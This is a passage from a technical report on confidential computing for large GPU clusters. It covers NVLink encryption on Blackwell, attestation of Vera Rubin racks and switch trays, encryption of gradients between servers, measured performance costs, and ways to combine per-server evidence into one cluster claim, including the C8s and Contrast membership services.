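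Working software took longer. Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight GPUs in one VM in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month listed a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per VM. A user in the forum thread tried eight and reported that NVLink did not show up. The thread ends with confirmation that eight B200 GPUs work with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container design now list multi-GPU support for the B200 and the newer B300. In that design, every GPU on the host must be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU VM must receive all of them.

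NVIDIA has published less about the NVLink keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain how the driver and a GPU use SPDM to agree on keys for PCIe, but not how two GPUs agree on keys for NVLink. Anyone verifying the system would want to know which component creates the NVLink keys, whether each pair of GPUs has its own, and how often they change.

It would also help to know whether the switches hold any keys. If only the GPUs hold them, the switches handle only ciphertext and can be left out of the trusted computing base for secrecy. If each link has its own encryption, every switch has to decrypt the data and encrypt it again, so a compromised switch could read everything that passes through it.

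*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* notes that confidential mode on the B200 blocks multicast, in which a switch copies one message to several GPUs. This is weak evidence that each pair of GPUs has its own key, since only one recipient could then decrypt the copied message. Protected PCIe on Hopper also blocks multicast, even though traffic between the GPUs is not encrypted there, so the restriction may have a different cause.

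### Evidence that the encryption is on

NVIDIA's version 3.0 GPU token has no claim showing that NVLink encryption is active, so the verifier has to infer this, as it does for bounce buffers. It can check that the hardware model is a Blackwell GPU, that the GPU passes attestation in confidential mode, and that the VM's measurements cover a driver recent enough to support encrypted NVLink.

The inference also holds only if Blackwell has no confidential mode that leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. That was true in August 2025, when NVIDIA supported Protected PCIe only on Hopper. The forum report of eight GPUs without NVLink also gives some support, because the early software seems to have left the link off instead of running it unencrypted. But that is only one report, and a signed claim would be much stronger evidence.

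Verifiers can at least distinguish the modes. Google Cloud's attestation interface has separate types for a single GPU, Protected PCIe and multi-GPU passthrough. A policy can then require switch evidence and a topology check for Protected PCIe, and a minimum driver version for multi-GPU passthrough on Blackwell.

### What NVLink encryption costs

The June 2026 benchmarking paper from the company Confidential.ai has the most detailed measurements. The tests ran on one server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs, four of which were used for the link tests. Each test compared a confidential run with an ordinary one on the same GPUs and disks.

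| Test | Ordinary | Confidential | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy between GPUs by the copy engines | – | – | 11 to 12% of bandwidth |
| Copy between GPUs by programs running on them | – | – | 18% of bandwidth |
| All-reduce: every GPU receives the sum of all contributions | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% of bandwidth |
| All-to-all: every GPU sends different data to every other | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% of bandwidth |
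| One small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times the delay |

The paper prints a 10 per cent loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but its own bandwidth figures give the larger losses shown here.

The effect on a real job depends on how much of its time it spends exchanging data between GPUs. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 per cent, which the paper attributes entirely to encrypted exchanges. If lower all-reduce bandwidth were the only cause, those exchanges would have to take up about 60 to 80 per cent of an ordinary training step. That seems high, so the longer delay on small messages probably contributes.

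Serving a finished model reduces throughput less. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 3 per cent of its throughput when split across eight GPUs and 1.5 per cent across four. The four-GPU version still delivered 94 per cent of the eight-GPU throughput, so using fewer GPUs reduced the loss with little drop in total output. Short answers lost much more, about 14 per cent with 1,024 tokens of input and only 256 of output, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the input and there was little output to spread that delay over.

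The loss also depends on how the operator splits the model across GPUs. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of each layer and then combine their results. MiniMax was run with tensor parallelism in its attention layers, and its loss rose from 9.0 per cent on inputs of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5 per cent on inputs of about 32,000. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was split without tensor parallelism, and its loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 per cent as inputs grew longer. The two tests used different models and different numbers of GPUs, so they do not isolate the effect of tensor parallelism. The opposite trends are still consistent with the encrypted exchanges in the attention layers causing MiniMax's growing loss.

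Part of the overhead comes from the launch delay described earlier, which is unrelated to NVLink and is about 12 microseconds on a single GPU. With all eight GPUs in the VM, each launch took about 31 microseconds. Software that bundles many small programs into one submission avoids most of this delay.

The paper leaves out start-up, attestation and traffic between servers, so its training figure is a lower bound for a job that spans many servers.

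### From eight GPUs to 72

Checking a rack differs from checking one server because a single NVLink network joins GPUs in different servers. Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's current rack, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA says it is in full production but does not mention confidential computing on the product page.

Nertney and Gilson did address it in their June 2026 talk at a confidential computing conference. According to the abstract, the talk would cover how attestation scales to the rack with Vera Rubin, including "NVIDIA's multi-node solution for CC". In the abstract, they call it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one trusted system. They also list wider problems, such as inconsistent implementations of the standards and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

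The abstract shows that NVIDIA has a multi-node design but does not describe it, including which connections the rack encrypts and what a verifier receives. Someone buying a rack for confidential work should ask for technical documentation on four points before relying on the announcement.

The CPU's confidential VM is the most basic of these. Vera's cores use the Arm architecture, so it has neither TDX nor SEV-SNP. The obvious candidate is Arm's own design for confidential VMs, the Confidential Compute Architecture, but neither the product page nor the abstract mentions it. Whichever design Vera uses, a verifier built for Intel and AMD evidence will need new certificate chains, reference values and rules for it.

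The buyer also needs to know how the rack protects the connection between CPU and GPU. In the servers described so far, bounce buffers or TEE-IO protect this connection, which runs over PCIe. In the rack, each Vera CPU shares a module with two Rubin GPUs and connects to them through NVLink-C2C, a faster link between chips that the PCIe encryption standard does not cover. A link inside a module is probably harder to tap than a cable or a slot, but a verifier still needs to know whether the link is encrypted.

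A third point is how several VMs share the NVLink network. Suppose that each Vera CPU runs one VM with its two GPUs. The rack then has 36 VMs and

72 × 71 ÷ 2 = 2,556 pairs of GPUs,

of which only 36 pairs belong to the same VM. The other 2,520 pairs cross from one VM to another. On an eight-GPU server, one driver controls both ends of every exchange and can check both GPUs. In this rack, a VM would usually control only one end, and it would need proof that the GPU at the other end is sound and belongs to a VM running the same job.

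If each of the rack's 36 VMs checked every other VM, the rack would need 36 × 35 = 1,260 checks. A coordinator could instead check each VM once, for a total of 36 checks, and then let the VMs' GPUs share keys. The coordinator would then be part of the trusted computing base, because a dishonest one could admit a GPU that belongs to someone else.

### The software that manages the NVLink network

The fourth point is who controls the switches. On a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode, the tool that runs in the VM requires Fabric Manager, so Fabric Manager is part of the software that the VM's owner can measure. According to a reply in the forum thread about failing switches, however, its use in the host or the guest differs between GPU generations.

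If Fabric Manager runs on the host, the server's owner controls it and the VM's quote does not cover it. A compromised manager might then route unencrypted data to a GPU outside the job. If traffic between GPUs is encrypted with keys it does not have, the manager could block or misdirect the traffic but could not read it. The vendors' threat model excludes this kind of denial of service.

The manager has a larger role in a rack, because an operator may want to divide the 72 GPUs among several customers. The manager might then control which GPUs can reach each other. A verifier should assume the manager is in the trusted computing base unless NVIDIA documents that the GPUs reject connections from outside their own job, however the manager configures them.

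### Evidence from the switches in a rack

NVIDIA has documented how the switches in a GB200 rack prove which firmware they have. The rack combines Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's earlier Grace CPUs. Its switches are in separate trays, each with two NVSwitch chips and a small computer that runs NVOS, NVIDIA's operating system for switches.

Each tray produces six pieces of evidence. Five are SPDM measurements of the firmware on the two NVSwitches, the management controller and a programmable chip, and of the computer's start-up firmware. The sixth is a signed statement from the computer's TPM, which covers the NVOS boot loaders and some start-up settings.

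A verifier collects an SPDM measurement in three steps.

1. It logs in to the tray's management controller over a dedicated network port and asks which components can attest.

2. It sends a request for one component, with a nonce. One of the tray's interfaces treats the nonce as optional and lets the controller generate one, so the verifier should always send its own.

3. It waits for the controller to finish the task, then downloads the signed measurements.

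The TPM's statement is not available from the management controller and has to come through a separate network, so a verifier that contacts only the controller will miss it.

Nertney and Gilson's abstract mentions "out-of-band attestation", which usually means fetching evidence over a management network like this one rather than through a VM. It works even when no VM is running, which suits a company tracking the firmware of a large fleet. But the cluster's owner normally controls the management network and its passwords, and could relay the request to a tray in another rack.

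The evidence also has gaps. A security chip beside each NVSwitch, not the switch itself, signs for the firmware image in the switch's storage. The TPM's statement covers only the boot loaders and settings, not programs that start later, including the network's management software if it runs on that computer.

The newer racks may close the gap for the switch chip. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch, used in Vera Rubin NVL72, among the devices that support SPDM attestation. NVIDIA publishes the reference values in CoRIM, a standard format, so that other organisations can build their own verifiers. A verifier could then identify the switches and their firmware, but this would not prove that the rack is running in a confidential mode.

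### Where the Grace Blackwell racks stand

The release notes for NVIDIA's confidential container design list Hopper and Blackwell servers with Intel or AMD processors, but not the Grace CPU or any Grace Blackwell rack. In July 2026, NVIDIA described multi-GPU confidential computing on Blackwell only for the B200 and B300 servers, with up to eight GPUs.

Neither source states that Grace Blackwell racks cannot support confidential computing. They are probably missing from the list because of their processor, since NVIDIA's design starts with a confidential VM and the list includes only Intel and AMD processors. A customer who needs confidential computing on Blackwell should therefore choose one of the listed eight-GPU servers. The owner of a GB200 rack can still give a verifier signed evidence of the switch trays' firmware, but that evidence does not show that the host cannot read the job's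 data.

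## Protecting and checking the network between servers

In the example job, each GPU is connected by NVLink to only seven others. It reaches the remaining 1,144 through network cards, cables and switches that the cluster's owner controls. In data parallelism, the simplest way to divide the work, every server trains its own copy of the model on different text. After each step, the servers add up their gradients (the numbers that show how to adjust each weight) over the network so that the copies stay the same. If a model is too large for one server, the operator splits its layers between several, which pass activations, or intermediate results, from one to the next. Weights also cross the network when the job loads or saves a checkpoint.

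The cluster claim has to cover the network because the network carries the gradients during training. Anyone who had the starting weights and recorded the summed gradients from every step could recompute the finished model. An attacker could also alter the gradients to change what the model learns without touching a GPU, and every attestation report would still pass.

### GPUDirect RDMA and why confidential mode blocks it

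AI clusters normally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between the memories of two machines without going through either operating system. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes two kinds of network that carry RDMA traffic. InfiniBand supports RDMA natively, and RoCE wraps the traffic in ordinary internet packets to run it over Ethernet.

*Demystifying NCCL* (2025) explains how NVIDIA's NCCL library uses these networks. Without RDMA, NCCL copies a gradient from the GPU into the server's main memory and sends it over TCP, the ordinary internet transport. With basic RDMA, NCCL still copies the gradient into main memory, but the network card reads it from there without the CPU's help. GPUDirect RDMA avoids that copy. The network card reads the gradient directly from GPU memory, and the receiving card writes it directly into the other GPU's memory.

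Confidential mode has to prevent this, because a host that controlled such a card could use it to read the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible on both Hopper and Blackwell, and do not include it in their separate list of features that a future release might enable.

The restriction still applied to Blackwell in June 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that confidential mode blocked GPUDirect RDMA on B200 GPUs with driver 595. According to the paper, TEE-IO should restore the direct path once both the GPU and the network card support it, but that support had not yet shipped for the tested system.

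According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA's October announcement of Confidential Bare Metal also extended confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, which NVIDIA's earlier lists of supported systems had left out, and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors. The article does not mention RDMA.

Grace Blackwell racks have the direct path in ordinary mode. NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration* describes a PCIe link between each GPU and a ConnectX-8 network card. The Grace CPU lacks a feature that direct transfers normally need, so the card handles them through a second PCIe function. A confidential version would probably have to lock and attest this second function too, because it reads GPU memory.

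NVIDIA describes a security domain for Rubin that covers one rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* likewise limits the protection to the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink domain. NVIDIA says the racks connect to each other through InfiniBand and Ethernet, but neither description of the protection includes those networks. The "multi-node solution" in Nertney and Gilson's abstract for the CC Summit (2026) may also be limited to the servers within one rack, since it lists only GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches for attestation. A buyer should assume that GPUDirect RDMA does not work between confidential Rubin racks unless NVIDIA documents that it does.

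### Encrypting inside the confidential VM

The most cautious design treats the whole network as hostile and encrypts everything before it leaves the VM, including any part of a gradient that a GPU in server 17 sends to a GPU in server 18.

1. The GPU in server 17 encrypts the gradient with a key that it shares with its driver and writes the result to the bounce buffer.

2. The driver decrypts the gradient into the VM's private memory.

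3. Software in the VM encrypts it again with a network key that it shares with the VM in server 18, and places the ciphertext in shared memory.

4. The network card reads the ciphertext and sends it to the card in server 18, which writes it to shared memory there.

5. The VM in server 18 decrypts the gradient and encrypts it with the key for its own GPU.

6. The GPU in server 18 decrypts the gradient and adds it to its own.

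The gradient is unencrypted only inside the two GPUs and in the private memory of the two VMs. The cards, cables and switches hold only ciphertext and stay outside the trusted computing base. However, each transfer requires six encryption or decryption operations, four of them on CPUs. Because Hopper lacks TEE-IO, this is the only one of the three designs that lets the example job keep its data from the hosts.

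NCCL can undermine this design because it chooses its own transport and does not encrypt what it sends. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) describes a pair of small servers on which NCCL fell back to TCP unnoticed because the software had not set up the RDMA network. The mistake only reduced speed, and the experimenters checked the transport on every launch in later tests.

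An encrypted tunnel usually protects only traffic that passes through the operating system's network software, which RDMA bypasses. If NCCL used RDMA in a confidential VM, it might place unencrypted gradients in shared memory, where the network card would collect them and the host could read them.

The approved VM image should therefore fix the transport and the network interface, so that the VM's measurements cover these settings. A customer can also compare the tunnel's traffic counter with the amount of data the job should be sending. If the counter barely increases while training continues, the gradients are bypassing the tunnel.

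The encrypted tunnel must also end at the right machine. If a VM accepts any partner that offers a key, it may encrypt its gradients and still send them to an impostor. Network keys should go only to VMs that have passed attestation for the same job.

### Encrypting in the network card

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. Encrypting traffic on the card saves the server's CPU time. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports NVIDIA's claim that its DOCA software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second without using the server's CPUs.

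The exchange between servers 17 and 18 starts as before, with the GPU sending its gradient to the VM through the bounce buffer. But an ordinary network card cannot read the VM's private memory, so the VM has to leave the gradient unencrypted in shared memory. The card encrypts the gradient and sends it to server 18, whose card decrypts it into shared memory. The VM there then collects it and encrypts it for its GPU.

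Encryption by the cards stops somebody who taps a cable from reading the gradient, but it doesn't stop a hostile host, because the gradient is now exposed to the host in both servers. The gradient is also unencrypted inside the cards. The VM could protect it from the host by agreeing a key with the card, as the driver does with the GPU, but the CPUs would then have to encrypt the data after all.

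The trusted computing base also includes the card's firmware and, on a DPU, the operating system. In a rented cluster, the operator normally controls that software. StorageReview describes ASTRA, the security architecture of NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU, as a single control point for setting up and isolating large AI systems. This helps an operator isolate its customers from one another, but a customer who wants protection from the operator would need to know who can change the card's keys and rules.

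Encryption in the card makes more sense with Confidential Bare Metal, where the AI company runs the host software itself. The company would still need to protect the PCIe link to the card, because the owner of the building could probe it.

### Assigning the card to the VM through TEE-IO

TEE-IO removes the exposure in shared memory by letting the VM accept the card as a trusted device and encrypting the PCIe link between them. If the card supports TEE-IO but the GPU does not, the gradient goes from the GPU through the bounce buffer to the VM's private memory, where the card reads it. The card then encrypts the gradient and sends it to server 18. The data is unencrypted inside the GPUs, VMs and cards, but the host cannot read it there.

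If the GPU also supports TEE-IO, the network card can read the gradient directly from GPU memory over a protected path. The CPUs no longer handle the data, so only the two GPUs and the two network cards hold it unencrypted. This would restore GPUDirect RDMA inside the trusted boundary.

PCIe encryption ends at the network card, so TEE-IO alone does not protect data on the cable between servers. A cluster could have an attested card in every server and still send gradients between servers unencrypted. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the card's network encryption is on, or that the VM encrypts the data before the card receives it.

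| Design | Where the gradient is in plain form | Network hardware to trust | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in the VM | GPUs and VMs | None | Works on Hopper and Blackwell |
| Encryption in an ordinary card | GPUs, VMs, shared memory and cards | Card, and the host at both ends | Does not protect against the host |
| TEE-IO for the card only, with encryption in the card | GPUs, VMs and cards | Card | Needs a supporting processor and card |
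| TEE-IO for card and GPU, with encryption in the card | GPUs and cards | Card | Not available on the B200 system tested in June 2026 |

### Evidence from cards, DPUs and switches

NVIDIA's device-attestation documents cover network cards, DPUs and switches. Whether a tenant can obtain a device's evidence depends mostly on who controls the connection to that device.

A VM in a rented server usually has access to a virtual network interface, not the physical card, so it cannot directly request the card's signed measurements. The tenant depends on the operator to fetch them through the server's management system. With TEE-IO, the VM receives the measurements directly and can forward them.

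Firmware measurements alone are not enough to verify that a DPU is protecting a job's traffic, because a DPU with approved firmware may have encryption switched off or use a key that the operator knows. Useful evidence would also cover the DPU's operating system, its encryption rules and the origin of its keys.

Checking the network depends heavily on the operator's cooperation. For example, NVIDIA requires a login for every method of retrieving evidence from the GB200 switch trays described earlier, and a tenant in a rented rack is unlikely to have one.

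The operator can relay a request containing the tenant's nonce but cannot forge the signed answer. The signed measurements cover the security chip's own firmware and both stored copies of each component's firmware, which makes it harder to hide an unapproved image in the spare copy. However, the operator could still send the request to a different tray.

These trays carry NVLink traffic inside one rack. InfiniBand and Ethernet switches carry traffic between servers, and a verifier concerned only with secrecy and tampering can ignore them if that traffic is encrypted end to end, unless the switches do part of the computing. Some of NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches can reduce traffic by adding gradients together in transit, a feature called SHARP, but they cannot do this with ordinary ciphertext. The operator must either turn SHARP off or give the switches access to the unencrypted gradients, which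 would bring every such switch into the trusted computing base.

### Measured costs

Published tests cover confidential training only within a single server, so they leave out the network.

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied data-parallel training before NVIDIA had released drivers for several GPUs in one confidential VM. They emulated the missing encryption with programs running on the GPUs. In a test on one H100, the emulation differed from real confidential mode by up to 16 per cent, depending on the model.

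| Hardware | Model | GPUs | Time per step, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated confidential GPUs | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 4 | 41.6 times |
| Emulated confidential GPUs | GPT-2-XL, larger transfers | 4 | 3.03 times |
| Emulated confidential GPUs | Average of the tested models | 8 | 16 times |
| B200 with Intel TDX | 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 1.13 times |
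| B200 with Intel TDX | 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 1.24 times |
| B200 with Intel TDX | About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 8 | 1.11 times |

The B200 results come from the June 2026 benchmarking paper and replace the emulation as a guide to NVLink, because Blackwell encrypts that traffic in hardware. But Lee and colleagues also explained why cost grows with the number of participants, and that reasoning still matters for the network. In a ring of n GPUs, each GPU divides its gradient into n pieces. The GPUs pass the pieces around once to add them up and again to share the totals, which takes 2(n − 1) steps. Each GPU encrypts and authenticates one piece and does the reverse for another at every step, giving

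4 × (n − 1) operations.

That is 12 operations for four GPUs and 572 for a ring of 144 GPUs, one from each server. The pieces also get smaller as the ring grows, and small pieces are inefficient. Lee and colleagues therefore sent gradients in larger groups. For GPT-2-XL, increasing the group size from 44 MB to about 430 MB cut the number of exchanges per training step from 145 to 9.

Larger groups should help between servers too. Split 144 ways, a 44 MB group gives pieces of about 0.3 MB, while a 430 MB group would give pieces of about 3 MB. On the B200 system, encrypted transfers between the VM and a GPU ran at 4.9 GB/s for pieces of 256 KB, 7.2 GB/s for 1 MB and 9.4 GB/s for 16 MB, so the larger pieces should travel roughly one and a half times as fast.

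### A rough estimate for 144 servers

The B200 figures allow an estimate of the missing network cost. Suppose that 144 such servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-weight model, with the weights divided among eight GPUs. At two bytes per gradient, each GPU has about 10.3 GB to combine with its counterparts in the other servers. A ring requires it to send, and also to receive,

2 × (143 ÷ 144) × 10.3 GB ≈ 20.4 GB per training step.

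A common 400-gigabit network card, one per GPU, could send this in about 0.4 seconds with GPUDirect RDMA. The encrypted path between VM and GPU runs at about 10 GB/s, so it would take about 2 seconds if sending and receiving overlap, or 4 if they share a processor core. They may well share one, since the benchmarking paper found that only about one core at a time handled each GPU's encryption. Adding threads did not help, and using 16 cut the transfer speed to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s.

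On one server, a training step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode and 13.95 seconds without it, a slowdown of 13 per cent. Adding the network times raises these to about 18 to 20 seconds and 14.4 seconds, a slowdown of roughly 24 to 38 per cent.

This is only an estimate. The loss would be smaller if the training software transferred some of the data while computing. The estimate also assumes that the CPUs encrypt network traffic without adding delay. Another test in the same paper measured only 3.5 GB/s towards the GPU, which would make the exchange much slower. Operators should therefore test at least two servers with the actual job before committing to a large cluster.

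At these rates, each GPU's PCIe connection would also carry 175 to 200 TB of ciphertext a day. In Protected PCIe mode, that much traffic could force VMs to restart more often to renew the keys.

The benchmarking paper describes a problem for inference services that use one group of servers to read the user's input and another to write the answer. The first group must send the second its key-value cache, the stored results of processing the input, usually by RDMA. At 10 GB/s, a 10 GB cache would take at least a second to leave the first GPU, compared with 0.2 seconds through a 400-gigabit network card. The paper includes no measurements of such a service. An operator can avoid the transfer by using the same GPUs for both stages, where the model and workload allow it.

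## Combining the servers' evidence into one claim about the cluster

Each of the 144 servers can now answer a challenge with evidence about its VM, eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, and the VMs can encrypt what they send each other. But the customer still has 144 separate answers, none of which includes information about the other servers. Even if all the answers pass, the customer can't tell whether every server in the job has answered or whether an outside machine has joined the job.

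### A signed bundle for one server

The same problem exists on a smaller scale inside a server. A verifier that checks devices through the management interface sends one request per device and gets a separately signed answer to each. It must then work out for itself which devices make up the server. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues at Microsoft and NVIDIA proposed a format that would replace these answers with one signed bundle. The proposal is an individual draft, not yet a standard.

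The bundle has two parts. One is a token signed by the lead attester, for example the server's root of trust, a component that anchors the checking of its firmware. The token contains the verifier's 32-byte nonce, the lead attester's identifier, measurements of the lead attester and the platform firmware, and one digest for each device:

digest = SHA-384(the device's evidence, in a fixed encoding).

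The other part holds the devices' signed evidence, byte for byte as they produced it. Each digest is 48 bytes regardless of the evidence's size, so the twelve GPUs and switches of a Hopper server would add only 576 bytes of digests to the token. Sun and colleagues' two-device example totals 1,682 bytes, but it uses dummy values for some of the evidence, and a real bundle would be considerably larger.

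Each device appears under a label such as `env.gpu.0`. The operator chooses the label, which identifies a place in the server rather than a particular chip. If a technician replaces a GPU, the label stays the same but the chip's identifier changes.

A program called the collector gathers the evidence and assembles the bundle. Sun and colleagues assume that it may be hostile. It can lose, reorder or mislabel evidence, but it cannot forge any because it has none of the devices' signing keys. The verifier then goes through six steps.

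1. It decodes the bundle and confirms that the encoding and algorithms are the ones the format allows.

2. It checks the lead attester's certificate chain and signature. The signature also covers a hash of the certificate, which stops an attacker from substituting a different certificate for the same key.

3. It compares the nonce with its challenge and checks the lead attester's identifier and measurements.

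4. It confirms that both parts of the bundle list exactly the same devices, then recomputes every digest.

5. It checks each device's own signature, certificates and nonce. A month-old GPU report inside a fresh token fails here.

6. It compares the identity that each device has proved with the identity expected under that label.

Step 5 is necessary even though the lead attester has already signed everything, because the lead attester signs whatever digests the collector gives it. A collector could invent a GPU report, compute its digest correctly and obtain a valid signature over it.

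### Why a valid bundle may be incomplete

If the collector on server 17 leaves one GPU out of both parts of the bundle, the two lists will still match, every digest will be correct and the signature will be valid. Sun and colleagues warn that the signature proves only that the included evidence is intact and fresh, not that the collector included everything or labelled it correctly.

The verifier therefore needs a platform manifest, a separate signed list of what the server should contain. The draft leaves the manifest's format to another document. If the manifest listed only "eight GPUs", the verifier could detect that one was missing, but it would have nothing to compare in step 6, and the collector could put a report from some other GPU under the missing GPU's label.

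*Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a car whose wheels each produce their own evidence. A verifier that examines individual wheels would approve every wheel on a car that is missing one. The paper therefore gives a separate verifier the job of examining how the components are arranged. In this example, it would check that the car has four wheels and that any fifth is in the holder for the spare. A cluster needs this second kind of check at two levels, for the devices in each server and for the servers in the job.

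The draft is also meant for operators checking their own machines. TDISP and evidence for tenants are outside its scope. The format does not prove which slot a device occupies or prevent relay attacks inside the server. A bundle can therefore show a tenant which firmware the server's GPUs have, but not that the tenant's VM is using those GPUs. Kostal and colleagues' format does provide evidence for tenants, but it covers only one VM and its GPUs.

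A tenant can still adapt the layout by making the confidential VM the lead attester, with the hash in its quote's report data replacing the digests. The advantage over the original arrangement is that the collector runs inside the VM, and the VM's measurements cover it.

### Four ways to cover 144 servers

In the simplest approach, the relying party checks the whole cluster itself. The customer's verifier receives 144 bundles and examines all 1,872 pieces of evidence. The customer has to trust only that verifier, the chips, and the software the chips are supposed to run. The work grows linearly with the number of servers, which is manageable, but every additional relying party has to repeat it.

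The customer may also lack the information to do it. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a maker may not want to reveal its reference values, and that a data centre's hardware changes too often for any one verifier to keep up with all of it.

One alternative is a hierarchy of verifiers. A lead verifier splits the evidence, sends each part to a verifier that can check it, and combines the signed results. Intel's composite service already works roughly like this when it forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA. A cluster could add a level, with nine verifiers that each check 16 servers and a lead verifier above them. The relying party would then check one signature, but it would have to trust the lead verifier completely. Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure, because a compromised one could approve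 anything. A relying party can reduce this risk by also requesting the signed partial results and checking a sample of them.

The verifiers can also form a chain, with each one adding its result and passing the evidence on. The relying party then has to trust every verifier in the chain. A chain seems poorly suited to a large cluster, since one slow verifier would delay all the others.

Alternatively, the servers could combine the evidence themselves as they pass it up a tree. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), a survey of methods for attesting large groups of devices, reports that trees are the most common arrangement. They suit small devices without enough memory to store their neighbours' reports, but losing or delaying one device affects every device below it. GPU servers have plenty of memory, so a tree would offer them little benefit to offset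 this weakness.

A membership service is a single attested program that checks each server when the server requests to join and gives it a certificate if it passes. The relying party checks the service and reads its list of members. It has to trust the service's code and whoever can change the rules for joining. The work of checking servers again grows in proportion to their number, and it recurs whenever certificates expire.

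Finally, the servers can attest each other. As with the VMs in a rack, the number of checks grows quickly if each server checks all the others, and 144 servers would need 144 × 143 = 20,592 checks. Even if every check passes, an outsider still has no signed list of the servers.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a working system that avoids most of these checks. A user's device verifies the attestation of a frontend server, which opens an encrypted connection to the next server, and so on to the machines that run the model. Connected servers check each other's credentials. A server receives its credentials only after passing attestation, so the design is partly a membership service. The user depends on later servers that the device never checks directly, and on reference values internal to Google.

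| Approach | What the relying party must trust, besides the chips and approved software | Server checks for 144 servers | Effect of doubling the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying party checks everything | Its own verifier | 144 for each relying party | Doubles the work |
| Hierarchy of verifiers | The lead verifier and those below it | 144, shared among the verifiers | Doubles the work |
| Membership service | The service, and whoever sets its rules | 144 in each renewal period | Doubles the work |
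| Servers attest each other | The servers that pass on trust | 20,592 if all check all | Quadruples the work |

For a training job, the membership service is probably the best choice. The servers already need certificates to encrypt their traffic to each other, so checking those certificates for the claim adds little work.

### How C8s admits a server

*C8s*, the confidential Kubernetes design from Confidential.ai, describes such a service in detail. Its Certificate Distribution Service runs in a confidential VM. No earlier service exists to check it, so the cluster's operator retrieves its evidence and verifies it by hand. The operator then signs and uploads an allow-list of software measurements. The operator repeats the check only when the service's own software changes or all copies of the service fail together.

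In *C8s*, a VM that wants to join goes through the following steps.

1. The VM generates a key pair, and the service sends it a nonce.

2. The VM returns evidence that contains the nonce and a hash of its public key. On a GPU server, it includes the GPUs' evidence.

3. The service checks the certificate chain, the signature, the nonce and the minimum firmware versions, and looks for the launch measurement on the allow-list.

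4. If everything passes, the service issues a certificate for the public key.

5. Other members accept connections only from holders of such certificates, and encrypt all traffic between them.

Members don't have to repeat the attestation for each connection, since the certificate shows that the service has already done it. For the example job, the service would also have to check the NVSwitches.

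*C8s* can draw the protected boundary around each pod (a group of containers that run together) or around a whole server. Pods can share GPUs only if the boundary is around the whole server. On a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode, the choice makes little difference because all eight GPUs belong to one VM either way.

Certificates last for hours, and a VM must pass attestation again to renew one. If the operator removes a measurement from the allow-list, VMs running that software leave the cluster when their certificates expire, so the operator doesn't need a separate list of revoked certificates. With six-hour certificates, 144 servers would need 576 checks a day, or one every two and a half minutes.

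If the service stops, existing members keep working until their certificates expire, but no new members can join. Theft of its signing key is much worse, because the thief could issue false certificates and impersonate members, though not decrypt traffic recorded earlier. In the example job, an impostor would receive gradients from the moment it joined.

### Lists of software and lists of machines

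The allow-list in *C8s* specifies which software may run but not which machines may run it. A genuine server in another building, or a 145th server, will pass if it runs the approved image. A customer who cares only about secrecy may not mind, because the extra server protects the data as well as the others do. But the service cannot show that the job runs on exactly these 1,152 GPUs.

Contrast, a similar product from Edgeless Systems, comes closer. Its membership service, the Coordinator, enforces a manifest. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* explains that the Coordinator's own attestation and the manifest together serve as a single statement about the whole deployment. The Coordinator automatically admits new instances that match the manifest.

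Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* describes optional lists of permitted AMD chips and Intel platforms. If a list is empty, the Coordinator accepts every chip. The documentation also warns that somebody has to read a chip's identifier at the machine itself, because an attacker could already have redirected a remote connection to a machine elsewhere. These lists cover only processors, so a cluster manifest would need similar ones for GPUs and switches.

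In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of Apple's AI services would run on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. For the most sensitive components, Apple's software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from different vendors. Apple also maintains an append-only ledger, a record that nobody can edit unnoticed, of all the Google Cloud hardware in this fleet. A job manifest has to be narrower than this ledger and name the machines assigned to a particular job.

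Whoever can edit these lists can change what the claim means. In *C8s*, the operator signs the allow-list, and the service shows outsiders only the current version and the one before it. An operator could approve a malicious image, withdraw it and then make one harmless change, and neither visible version would list the image. *C8s* leaves a complete public history of the list to future work.

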